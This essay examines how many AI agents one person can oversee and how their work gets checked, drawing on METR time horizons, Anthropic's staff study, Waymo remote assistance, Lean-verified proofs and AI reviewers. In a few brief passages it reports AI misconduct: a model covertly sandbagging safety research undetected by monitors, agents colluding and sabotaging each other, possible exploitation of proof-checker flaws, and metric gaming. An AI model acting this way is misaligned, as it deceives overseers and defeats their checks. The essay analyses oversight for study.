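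Later work on robots likewise found that teams with spare capacity can outperform teams running near their limit. Operators also misjudge how long a robot can manage alone. They may step in too early, which wastes their attention, or too late, which wastes the robot's time. Simple versions of the formula have therefore tended to overestimate fan-out. In practice, the ratio has ranged from two or three operators for one robot to one operator for 12 to 16 robots.

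### When agents run for longer

Longer runs let one person oversee more agents, as long as each run doesn't also need more attention. But a longer run usually produces more to review. The table compares three possibilities, starting from the same example.

| Unattended run | Span if attention stays at 5 minutes | Span if attention doubles when the run quadruples | Span if attention grows in proportion to the run |
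|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 hours | 25 | 13 | 7 |
| 8 hours | 97 | 25 | 7 |

Most likely, each run needs a fixed amount of the overseer's time for instructions, plus some more for every hour of work. Say an overseer spends 2 minutes on instructions and 6 minutes reviewing each hour of an agent's output. One person can then oversee 7 agents if runs last 30 minutes, and 10.6 if they last 8 hours. Longer runs can't raise the number above 11 unless the firm cuts review time, because every 66 minutes of running and review includes 6 minutes of the overseer's time.

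AI systems can do longer tasks than they used to. The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models' abilities. A model's *time horizon* is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

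If unattended running time also doubled at that rate, a 30-minute run would become a 5-hour run within a year. The number of agents one person can oversee would rise from 7 to about 60 if each run still needed only 5 minutes of attention, but would stay at 7 if the attention needed grew in proportion to running time.

A time horizon measures how long a task would take a person, and an agent may finish sooner. An agent that works ten times as fast as a person finishes a 27-hour task in 2.7 hours. If each review takes 30 minutes, one person can oversee 6.4 of these agents. An agent working at human speed would run for the full 27 hours, so one person could oversee 55. Both overseers get the same amount done, because each can review two tasks an hour. Once an overseer is fully occupied, output depends on how much attention each task needs, and faster agents reach that limit with fewer copies.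 A firm that tracks only the number of agents per person could see that number fall as agents get faster and wrongly conclude that oversight has got worse.

Overseers also spend time on failed attempts. At the horizon, half of all attempts fail. If an overseer needs 30 minutes to recognise a failure, the same as to approve a success, each usable result takes an hour of their time on average. Firms that want each person to oversee more agents may do better with tasks well within the horizon, where agents fail less often.

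How far the METR figures apply to ordinary work is disputed. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons were much less certain. METR has to estimate how long people need for each task, and a systematic error in those estimates as large as the normal spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

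A bigger problem for overseers is that the longest time horizons come from tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents do much worse when graders judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some tasks that call for judgement. Models asked to design new tests for AI systems produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

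Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style estimates of AI time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the two companies. For models of the same general ability, at an 80 percent success rate, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison extrapolates from one set of tests to another, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. Still, even a gap a tenth that size would matter to a firm deciding how long to leave an agent alone.

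A more direct measure is how much an agent does before it needs help. Anthropic found that its coding agent, Claude Code, generally took about 20 actions before it needed human input in August 2025, up from about 10 six months earlier.

### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

In October 2026 Anthropic published unusually detailed figures on what happens when most of a company's staff oversee agents. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied the company's employees over a period in which it tripled in size. They interviewed 17 employees and used employment records, logs of AI use, staff surveys, calendars, messaging patterns, measures of output and interviewers' scorecards for job applicants.

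By August 2026, agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of the study by Wilmers and colleagues, gives a figure of 19 hours for the research organisation alone. The agent hours cover interactive sessions, which an employee starts and directs, and include the work of any helper agents. They exclude waits of more than 30 minutes but may include shorter pauses. Wilmers and colleagues calculated employee hours by multiplying the number of employees by 40 hours a week.

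At six agent-hours per employee-hour, each employee may oversee fewer than six agents at once. The ratio amounts to 240 agent-hours a week for each employee. If the agents did all this work during a 40-hour working week, six would be running at a time, but if they worked evenly through all 168 hours of the week, the average would be 1.4. For the research staff, the same calculation gives a range of 4.5 to 19. Some of those agents would also be helpers that report to another agent, so the employee may never deal with them.

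News reports disagree about when agents first did more work than people. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (2026) dates this to March 2026, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), citing a Guardian article, gives May. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, the March date is based on a count that includes agents running without an employee directing them, which may explain the difference.

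#### Agents that wait and text that nobody reads

Agents spent about 80 percent of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. At that rate, someone with ten sessions open has two agents working on average, and opening an eleventh will achieve little. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It may matter very little to a firm that pays by the token. But a company whose agents mostly wait for people would gain more from saving its employees' attention than from adding copies.

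Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long each employee would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results by department:

| Department | Hours of reading per week | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

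A week has only 168 hours, so the engineers can't be reading most of the text their agents produce. An engineer who spent ten hours a week reading would get through 2.4 percent of it. Much of the text presumably doesn't need a reader, since agents write notes to themselves and run commands whose results nobody has to see. The overseer has to find the small part that someone should read.

Having a person read an agent's output is also far more expensive than generating it. At the study's assumed 0.75 words per token, a person reads 20,000 tokens in an hour. Generating that much text with Claude Fable 5 costs $1, while paying the overseer in the earlier examples to read it costs $100. The agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run each averaged about 148,000 tokens an hour, which would take more than seven hours to read, so a person reading every word couldn't keep up with even one of them.

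Agents are also bad at showing which requests are urgent. One engineer in the study compared them to a group of children in which the one who wants a juice box opened sounds as alarmed as the one who is bleeding. Hochstein links this to an old finding that automated machines make poor team members when they have no model of what the people around them are doing. In the fan-out formula, every unnecessary interruption shortens *T* and adds another switch.

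#### Managing agents as a job

Employees responded by building tools to manage the agents, and the study calls this work "meta-work". They wrote standing instructions, built dashboards, and had agents review output and sort through requests from other agents. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the number of guides staff had written for agents grew from a few hundred to 8,500.

Meta-work, or managing agents rather than doing the work itself, rose from 10 percent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026, and reached 29 percent in the infrastructure department. These figures come from an automatic classifier that read 2,000 one-line session summaries. Some press coverage reported the 22 percent as a share of employees' time, but it is a share of sessions. In an April 2026 survey, a fifth of the answers to an open question described a role shifting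 from doing work to "managing Claudes".

An hour spent on a good guide can save a few minutes of instruction every time an agent uses it, which can let everyone in the department oversee more agents. But the guides need updating, and someone has to notice when an agent that filters requests hides an important one.

The median employee also spent 20 percent longer in meetings than a year earlier. Some of that increase comes from the company's growth and its hiring in sales and finance, but meeting time still rose 16 percent among technical staff who manage nobody.

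#### Output per person

By mid-2026, engineers were each submitting about five times as many code changes as in December 2025. Salespeople closed more deals and lawyers processed more contracts. The company was also growing very fast, which could have raised several of these figures even without AI.

To separate the two effects, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who took up coding agents with 74 who hadn't yet. They counted an engineer as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. They measured how each person's output changed after adoption and subtracted changes that affected everyone in the same calendar month. This removes fixed differences between engineers, such as some always having been more productive. Adopters' code output rose sharply.

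Wilmers and colleagues also compared quality, measuring how much agent-written and hand-written code was deleted or reversed by other changes within 90 days. They found no significant difference between the two for the same person, month and part of the codebase. That is reassuring, given how little of the output anyone can read. But the measure misses faults that nobody notices within 90 days, and faults may last longer in code that few people read.

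#### Fewer junior hires

Between early 2025 and mid-2026, the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27 to 9 percent, and the junior share of all its technical staff fell from 21 to 14 percent. The shares hardly changed in the non-technical departments. In an April 2026 survey, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI.

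These percentages are shares of technical hires, and Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the study as saying that the total number of those hires was still increasing. If the total had tripled, a fall from 27 to 9 percent would have left the number of juniors hired unchanged, so the figures don't show whether the company hired fewer juniors, or how many fewer.

The change fits what overseers do. Agents can increasingly do the well-defined tasks that junior engineers usually carry out, but setting those tasks and judging the results takes experience. Hiring managers put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement and less on technical expertise and implementation, and interviewers for technical jobs mentioned skill with AI tools in about 15 percent of assessments, up from 5 percent. Hochstein worries that an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of overseers,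 because senior engineers start as junior ones. Wilmers and colleagues offer no remedy. Anthropic gives its staff shares, watches for jobs at risk and moves people into new roles, but they acknowledge that none of this directly helps people the company never hires.

#### How far the figures apply elsewhere

Anthropic sells the product whose effects it measured, and it published the study weeks before it went public. Bot Mutiny reports that outside researchers who spoke to the Guardian questioned Anthropic's motives and framing. 박정환 notes that the company released only charts and totals, so nobody else can redo the analysis.

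Even if its figures were perfect, the company would be an unusual one to generalise from. Its staff know the models unusually well, and it can run them at cost, so employees have less reason than a paying customer to limit their use. Wilmers and colleagues warn that "tool adoption is not random". Engineers may have adopted agents just as they started work that suited the tools, and comparing them with later adopters can't rule that out. The finding that human attention has become the bottleneck is easier to believe, partly because it is less flattering to a company that sells agents.

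Heavy use extends beyond Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic says Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and the company's analysis of about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 covered some 235,000 people.

### Remote assistants for robotaxis

One person oversees many more driverless taxis than office agents. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has the clearest published numbers of any operator. As of 17 February 2026, it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant.

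That ratio counts parked and charging cars, but Waymo's other figures allow an estimate for moving cars alone. Its cars drove more than four million miles and provided more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 340 miles and 34 rides for each hour an assistant was on duty. At an assumed average speed of 15 miles an hour, each assistant would have overseen about 23 moving cars and could have given each car an average of 2.6 minutes of attention an hour.

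So little attention is enough because the assistants don't drive or watch every car. They respond when a car's software sends a specific request for information, and the software can use or reject their advice, Futurism reports. Typical jobs range from checking whether a car is empty or clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, according to *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*. A separate team in the United States deals with collisions and emergency services. In rare cases its members can prompt a car that has stopped on a motorway shoulder to creep forward at 2 miles an hour, but Waymo said they had never done this on American roads in normal service, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

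Waymo's assistants do only one part of an overseer's usual work, which is answering the cars' questions. Passengers choose the destinations, and nobody has to review a completed ride to find out whether it reached the right place. A car can also often stop safely while it waits for an answer. Few office tasks have all these advantages, so Waymo's ratio of 43 cars per assistant doesn't show that an office employee could oversee 43 agents.

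Rules can also limit how many agents one person oversees. According to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs, but have since loosened the requirement. In the United States, Senator Markey's office asked seven companies about remote assistance in February 2026, including how often people intervene.

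Overseeing many cars per person also depends on the cars needing help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area for at least part of the day. The cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm it is safe to go. The surge in requests delayed some answers and added to the congestion. If 800 cars asked at once and each answer took 30 seconds, 70 assistants would need almost six minutes to reach the last car.

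Office agents can also get stuck at the same time. A changed password or a faulty software update could stop every agent in a company within minutes, and copies of one model are likely to get stuck at the same point. A firm that decides how many agents each person oversees based on the average number of questions they ask will have too few overseers when many agents need help at once.

### What overseers miss when the span grows

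An office agent may hand in a tidy report that contains a mistake without flagging it, whereas a Waymo car can stop and request help when it is unsure. The office agent's overseer therefore has to find the mistake unprompted, which people are not good at.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what a machine recommends without looking properly for evidence against it. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues had people monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem that was plainly visible on the gauges, its users missed it 41 percent of the time. People without an aid missed the same problems 3 percent of the time.

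Attention also fades when there is rarely anything to find. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer moving round a dial and report its occasional double jumps, much as a radar operator watches for a faint signal. They missed noticeably more double jumps after the first half-hour.

Better AI can make both problems worse. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, a researcher at Harvard, hired 181 professional recruiters to assess job applications with help from an AI system. Those with the more accurate system spent less time on the applications and judged them less accurately than those with the weaker one. Overseeing twenty agents is harder than assessing one application at a time, but the incentive is the same, because the more often an agent is right, the less an overseer gains from checking each piece of its work.

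Shorter reviews miss more serious errors even if the overseer stays fully alert. Suppose every agent produces one piece of work an hour. Someone overseeing 5 agents then has 12 minutes to review each piece, and someone overseeing 20 has 3 minutes. If 12 minutes of review catches 90 percent of serious errors, and each 3 minutes catches the same fraction of the errors still there, then 3 minutes catches only 44 percent.

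In the original cost example, moving from a span of 5 to a span of 20 saved $15 per agent-hour. Here it also lets through about 2.3 more errors per 100 pieces of work, so the larger span saves money only if a missed error costs the firm less than about $650. An error in the first draft of a sales email surely costs less than that. A wrong figure in a contract could cost far more, so a firm using agents for contracts should keep the smaller span or find a cheaper way to catch errors.

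If the agents improve until only 1 percent of their work contains an error, the break-even cost rises to about $3,200, and the larger span makes sense for more kinds of work. That assumes the overseer still catches 44 percent of the errors in those 3 minutes. After a long run of faultless work, the overseer may catch a smaller share, and probably won't notice the decline because they don't know which errors they missed.

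## Who checks the work: people, automatic tests or other AI systems

The more agents a person oversees, the less time each piece of work gets and the more errors slip through. A firm can hire more overseers, find a cheaper way to check, or let the work go out unchecked. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that competition will push many firms to leave it unchecked. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.)

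### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

Catalini and colleagues compare two costs for every task. One is the cost of having an AI system do it, and the other is the cost of having a person establish that the result is good:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task / (compute × knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × delay before the truth comes out / expert's experience

A task counts as difficult if the right answer depends on many things that are hard to measure, so business strategy is more difficult than sorting invoices. The cost of automating tasks keeps falling because compute and knowledge, including public information and the firm's own data, keep growing. Human checking also helps lower this cost, because developers can use experts' corrections to train the next system.

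The delay in the second formula ranges from milliseconds, for a coding mistake that stops a program from running, to years, for a venture capital investment. Catalini and colleagues treat delay as a cost because whoever approved the work remains responsible for it until the result comes in. Experience lowers this cost because an expert can foresee some outcomes without waiting for them. But experience may raise wages by more than it cuts checking time. If a senior lawyer checks a contract twice as fast as a junior one but earns two and a half times as much, the check costs 25 percent more.

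Catalini and colleagues expect the cost to automate to fall much faster than the cost to verify, because firms can buy more compute but experts need years to gain their experience. They sort tasks by whether AI is cheaper than a person and whether checking costs less than the *verification budget*, the most a firm will pay to have the output checked. The table gives their names for the four groups, with an illustrative example of each.

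| | Checking fits the budget | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is cheaper** | Safe Industrial Zone: code with thorough tests | Runaway Risk Zone: a five-year company strategy |
| **A person is cheaper** | Human Artisan Zone: repairing a leaking pipe | Pure Tacit Zone: rebuilding trust in a divided team |

As automation gets cheaper, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. Those in the right-hand column end up in the Runaway Risk Zone, where a firm can produce a lot of work that it can't afford to check.

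### When skipping the check pays

A firm could refuse to use agents for work it can't check. Whether it does depends largely on who pays for the errors. A check is worth buying if

chance of an error × share of errors the check catches × loss the firm bears > cost of the check

Suppose a firm sells contracts drafted by agents, and one in 50 contains an error that will cost somebody $10,000. A lawyer can check a contract for $100 and catch 90 percent of these errors. The check prevents $180 of harm on average, so it is worth its price to society. But if the firm pays for only 40 percent of the harm, because many customers never trace a loss back to the contract, the check saves the firm $72, which is less than the check costs.

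A rival that skips the check is then $28 better off on every contract. If customers can't tell checked contracts from unchecked ones, the careful firm has to accept lower profits or stop checking too. Catalini and colleagues add that a firm's checking also helps its competitors, who can learn from the errors it finds and copy its tools. Each firm therefore has a reason to leave the checking to others.

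In this example, the firm will pay for the check if it bears at least 56 percent of the harm. It bears all the harm when the work is for its own use, as with an error in its own payroll. Customers can make it bear more of the harm if they discover failures quickly and can take their business elsewhere. A shop whose website crashes an hour after an update knows who is responsible, but a pension fund may not discover a subtle error in a forecast for ten years. Courts and regulators can also increase the firm's share of the harm.

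An insurer can make a firm account for distant losses now by charging a higher premium for unchecked work. But it needs a record of past claims to set that premium, and a new kind of agent has none. Copies of one model could also fail for thousands of customers in the same week, so an insurer can't count on claims averaging out as they do for house fires. Catalini and colleagues nevertheless expect successful suppliers to sell guaranteed results, and the best human checkers to work for a few companies rich enough to cover the losses.

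The argument is convincing for harm that is slow, widely spread or hard to trace, but it goes too far as a description of the whole economy. In the model, unchecked work adds nothing to output even if it is right, and 49 of the 50 contracts in the example were fine. Catalini and colleagues don't estimate how much work falls into each group, and they only sketch how insurance and AI checkers would work, leaving the full mathematics for a later version.

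Some evidence comes from open-source software projects, where programmers and agents propose changes to shared code through *pull requests*. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Duma and colleagues that found many AI-generated pull requests get no review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites studies that found code quality didn't explain why some agents' pull requests were accepted without comment. Much public code is low-stakes, so a bank may review agents' code quite differently.

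### Automating only part of a task

A firm can also give AI the part of a task it does cheaply and leave the rest to people. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can be cheaper than full automation, even when full automation is technically possible. Accuracy gets more expensive as it rises, so going from good to nearly perfect can cost many times as much as getting to good, while saving only the last bit of labour.

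In an invented example, a firm pays $100,000 a year for people to inspect photographs of damaged cars. It can train an AI system to do the job, but each halving of the system's error rate doubles its cost. People handle the photographs the system can't.

| Accuracy | Cost of AI | Remaining wages | Total for one firm | Total per firm if 100 firms share the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $5,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 | $20,050 |
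| 90% | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $10,100 |
| 95% | $20,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 | $5,200 |
| 99% | $100,000 | $1,000 | $101,000 | $2,000 |

A single firm does best at 90 percent and would lose money by going to 99 percent. When a hundred firms share the cost of the system, 99 percent is cheapest. People still do a very small share of the work at that level, because going to 99.9 percent would raise the cost per firm to $10,100.

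Li and colleagues estimated these trade-offs for *computer vision*, the use of AI to interpret images. They identified 420 tasks in 263 occupations and surveyed 3,778 workers and other experts about the accuracy each task needs. For firms acting alone, AI was worth using for work that accounts for about 11 percent of the pay for these tasks, and most of the saving came from partial automation. That share rose sharply when many firms used one system, and the firms that adopted it typically automated most of the task.

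Agents built on language models look more like the shared system, because one supplier spreads the cost of training over millions of users. Li and colleagues expect their reasoning to apply to these agents, but they measured only vision. The example also assumes that people know which tenth of the photographs the system can't handle. If the system gets a tenth wrong without flagging the errors, somebody has to look at every photograph, and most of the saving disappears. Partial automation therefore needs a cheap way to find the errors.

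### Human review

In June 1993 the mathematician Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, several mathematicians then began checking it intensively, and two months later a question from one of them exposed a serious gap. Wiles took a year to fix it, with some help from a former student. The checking worked, but it took months of effort by some of the few people able to follow the argument.

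No mathematician can check every result they use. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck", in which researchers rely on papers by people they know or in journals they respect. Managers do much the same when they approve a report without reading it because the analyst is usually careful.

Many business tasks have no substitute for an expert's judgement. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls software the exception, because programs can check code and mistakes show up quickly. A qualified lawyer has to assess legal work. In long-range planning, nobody has a right answer to compare the plan with, and early mistakes affect every later step.

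Firms with few experts can have them check a sample of the agents' work. Suppose agents assess 1,000 insurance claims a day and get 2 percent wrong. An expert who checks 50 at random will find about one error, and the other 19 or so will reach customers. If a faulty update raises the error rate to 10 percent, a sample of 50 will contain about five errors, with only a 0.5 percent chance of containing none. Sampling takes little expert time and helps firms notice when agents get worse, but it doesn't catch errors in the claims left unchecked.

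Experts can also concentrate on actions that are hard to undo. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter controls on a financial trade or a deleted database than on a draft email. They also note that monitoring an AI system closely enough for high-stakes work may cost so much that a human worker is cheaper.

### Automatic tests and computer-checked mathematics

Having a person check a piece of work costs about as much the thousandth time as the first, while an automatic test is expensive to write but almost free to run. A test that costs $50,000 to develop adds $50 to the cost of each piece of work if the firm uses it 1,000 times, and 50 cents if it uses it 100,000 times. Catalini and colleagues count such tests as ordinary machine work, so their "cost to verify" covers only the checking that remains after the tests.

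Anthropic's Fermat proofs showed in 2026 how much human checking a very good automatic test can replace. The proofs were written in Lean, a language that a computer can check, so nobody had to read them line by line to know whether the reasoning was valid. In the first run, which took 11 days, AI agents wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Tianyi Peng, the researcher directing them, occasionally told them which parts to do next.

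The run produced about 6 billion tokens of output. That would cost about $240,000 at the $40 per million tokens listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). According to Martin, the later run with 1,000 agents needed a third as many tokens, about $80,000 worth, and produced a proof one-seventh as long. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* points out that a mathematician already held a five-year grant for the same work.

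*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a larger project that followed in October, in which the company Axiom Math translated the classification of finite simple groups into Lean. This theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Some 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines in 24 days. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 60 working years to read them.

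The project also tested human review. It found 34 noteworthy problems, and many misprints and other small errors, in work that experts had relied on for decades. The theorem held up, but one published argument had a fault that the team had to work around.

#### What people still had to do

The proof assistant Lean can check that a proof is valid, but not whether the statement it proves is the one people care about. If somebody stated Fermat's Last Theorem only for positive whole numbers less than 1, Lean would accept a very short proof because no such numbers exist, but that proof wouldn't help to prove the actual theorem.

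Testa (2026) warns in *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2* that AI systems are more prone than people to write definitions and statements that miss the intended meaning. People tend to notice such mistakes quickly. Checking definitions and statements is a much better use of an overseer's time than reading the proof, since a statement may fit on one page even if the proof runs to millions of lines.

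A third proof, released on 20 November, shows how little people may need to read. It settles the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced it with Anthropic's Claude. It runs to 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later after answering four questions:

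- Is the statement right? It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of Lean mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
- Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process it without errors? Dozens of people reported that it did.
- Does the code prove that statement? Two independent tools compared them and found an exact match.
- Is the proof valid? Several separately written checkers accepted it.

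Only the first of these requires human judgement about meaning, and experts had made that judgement before the proof existed, so Alpöge had no opportunity to choose a more convenient version of the problem. The machine work was also quick. In the checks Sutherland (2026) ran with Claude's help, described in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, one independent checker checked the whole proof in about 28 minutes.

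The amount of human work depends on how much is in place beforehand. Anthropic could take its statement of Fermat's theorem from Mathlib. Axiom needed a plan of the whole classification, which it gave the agents at the start, and it consulted experts in group theory. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 contributors. Many of them worked on engineering, but 31 people for dozens of agents is still a low ratio of agents to people. Automatic checking meant that people didn't have to read the proofs to verify them, but they still had to do much of the preparation.

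#### Faults in the checker

A firm that relies on an automatic test has to trust the test. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a flaw that would have let a malicious program get a false proof accepted (Lean, 2026). Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding such flaws. Some people worried that an agent might exploit one to avoid the work of a real proof, though Breitner hadn't seen an agent try this without being asked. Developers responded with more checkers, of which there are now 36, and checkers that come with their own proofs of correctness. A false proof would have to get past several programs with different flaws.

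A proof that a program is correct can also miss errors in the software that runs it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of a data-compression program that had been proved correct. The test exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime, which the program needs to run. The proof covered only the program and assumed that everything the program relied on worked.

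Few firms can state what they want as exactly as a mathematician can, but many can test parts of a job automatically. A program can confirm that the figures in a financial report add up and match the accounts, so the overseer can focus on whether the report's conclusions are sensible. A badly chosen test can make matters worse, though. Agents that have to raise a customer-satisfaction score may find ways to do so without making customers more satisfied.

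### AI reviewers and AI managers

A firm can have another AI system review work that needs judgement. The reviewer may be a second copy of the model that did the work, with different instructions, or a model from another company. It typically approves the work, sends it back or passes it to a person. The firm can then buy oversight by the hour, like any other agent work.

Suppose agents produce 1,000 reports a day and 50 contain a serious error. A person takes 12 minutes to check a report, at a cost of $20, and catches 90 percent of the errors. An AI reviewer costs 50 cents a report, catches 80 percent of the errors and wrongly flags 4 percent of the good reports. People check only the reports it flags. In the last row of the table, the reviewer shares many of the agents' blind spots and catches only 40 percent of the errors.

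| Who checks | Daily cost | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| People check everything | $20,000 | 5 |
| AI reviewer, people check what it flags | $2,060 | 14 |
| AI reviewer that shares many blind spots | $1,660 | 32 |

The better AI reviewer saves almost $18,000 a day and lets through nine more errors, so it is worth using if an error costs less than about $2,000. The reviewer with shared blind spots is worth using only if an error costs less than about $680. A firm that looked only at its daily results might still prefer it, because it costs $400 less than the better reviewer and flags 58 reports instead of 78, which makes the agents seem more reliable.

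#### How AI review compares with human review

Software has the most data. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that programmers adopted 56.5 percent of the code changes suggested by human reviewers and 16.6 percent of those suggested by AI agents. The adopted AI suggestions increased the code's length and complexity more than the adopted human ones did.

Adoption is an imperfect measure, because programmers may ignore good advice from an AI or follow bad advice from a senior colleague. The gap still matters for costs, because programmers read about six AI suggestions for every one they adopt, compared with fewer than two from a person. An AI reviewer may be cheap to run, but reading its suggestions takes up expensive human time. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) cites studies in which AI reviewers reduced manual effort but could also add comments without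 speeding up reviews.

AI and human reviewers also look for different things. More than 95 percent of the AI comments were about defects or improvements to the code. People also asked what the code was for, discussed testing and shared knowledge with colleagues. An AI reviewer can take over part of the search for bugs without checking whether anybody needed the change.

People exchanged 11.8 percent more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code, which suggests that AI-written code takes more effort to review. However, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* notes that studies in this field often use the same collection of pull requests and still reach opposite conclusions about review effort, depending on which agents and projects they include.

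#### Copies that approve each other's mistakes

Votes among copies of one model, or reviews by a copy, add little information if the copies make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a question with four options, models that chose at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Real models agree more when they share a developer or basic design, and when both are highly accurate.

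Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. They make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those that remain may be mistakes that a second good model would also make. Catalini and colleagues therefore worry that AI checkers will create false confidence. A firm's records would show that it had checked nearly everything, while errors shared by the AI worker and its checker kept getting through.

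Buying an AI reviewer from another company may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and models built specifically to make decisions graded work against written criteria. The two kinds of judge tended to be wrong about the same pieces, and sending work from one to the other brought small gains. This held across suppliers and for their more expensive models. Some of the apparent errors may be disagreements among the human graders, or conventions the criteria left out. If so, a firm might gain more from writing clearer criteria than from adding another AI judge.

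A firm with access to a model's internal workings can try a *probe*, a small program that reads the numbers inside the model as it processes a claim and estimates whether the claim is true. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested probes on 15 open-weight models from five families. The probes' errors were at least as correlated between models as the errors in the models' written answers, and were harder to detect. The models judged fixed claims, and the correlation may be even higher when one model judges another's writing.

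An AI reviewer can also miss deliberately bad work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its monitors mostly failed to detect when one of its models covertly did poor work on some safety research tasks.

#### Layers of AI supervision

In larger systems, firms divide supervision among several AI systems and ordinary programs. Besides the lead agent and the automatic grader, for example, Anthropic's 1,000-agent team had an AI classifier that checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and a monitor that reviewed the agents' actions afterwards. The agents had no internet access, so any harmful action the classifier missed could do only limited damage.

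These checks catch different failures, so using both is far more useful than running two copies of the grader. A grader would accept a valid proof even if the agent had deleted a colleague's files while producing it. The classifier might stop the deletion but couldn't judge the mathematics.

Using AI agents as managers creates its own problems. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent may be reluctant to challenge instructions from a person or another agent. If a manager slightly misunderstands a request, every agent below it may faithfully carry out the wrong task, and reviewers who have only the manager's instructions will approve the results. Anthropic has also seen agents in its experiments collude with and sabotage one another.

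One remedy is to stop the work when something looks doubtful. The Chinese news article *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes a Tsinghua University system that uses all three kinds of check. Agents translate published mathematics into Lean, a computer checks the proofs, and a separate review compares the translation with the source. Doubtful cases go to a person. In about seven months the system proved four major theorems, including one that had taken 15 people six years. The system has to recognise which cases are doubtful, and it can't do that when the translator and the reviewer make the same error.

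### Checking work that nobody understands

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof before anyone had understood it, according to the German news site KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026). People could rely on the proof because they understood the statement being proved and how the checkers worked. They could rely on a superintelligent system's proof for the same reason, as long as they could still read the statement and the system couldn't tamper with the checkers.

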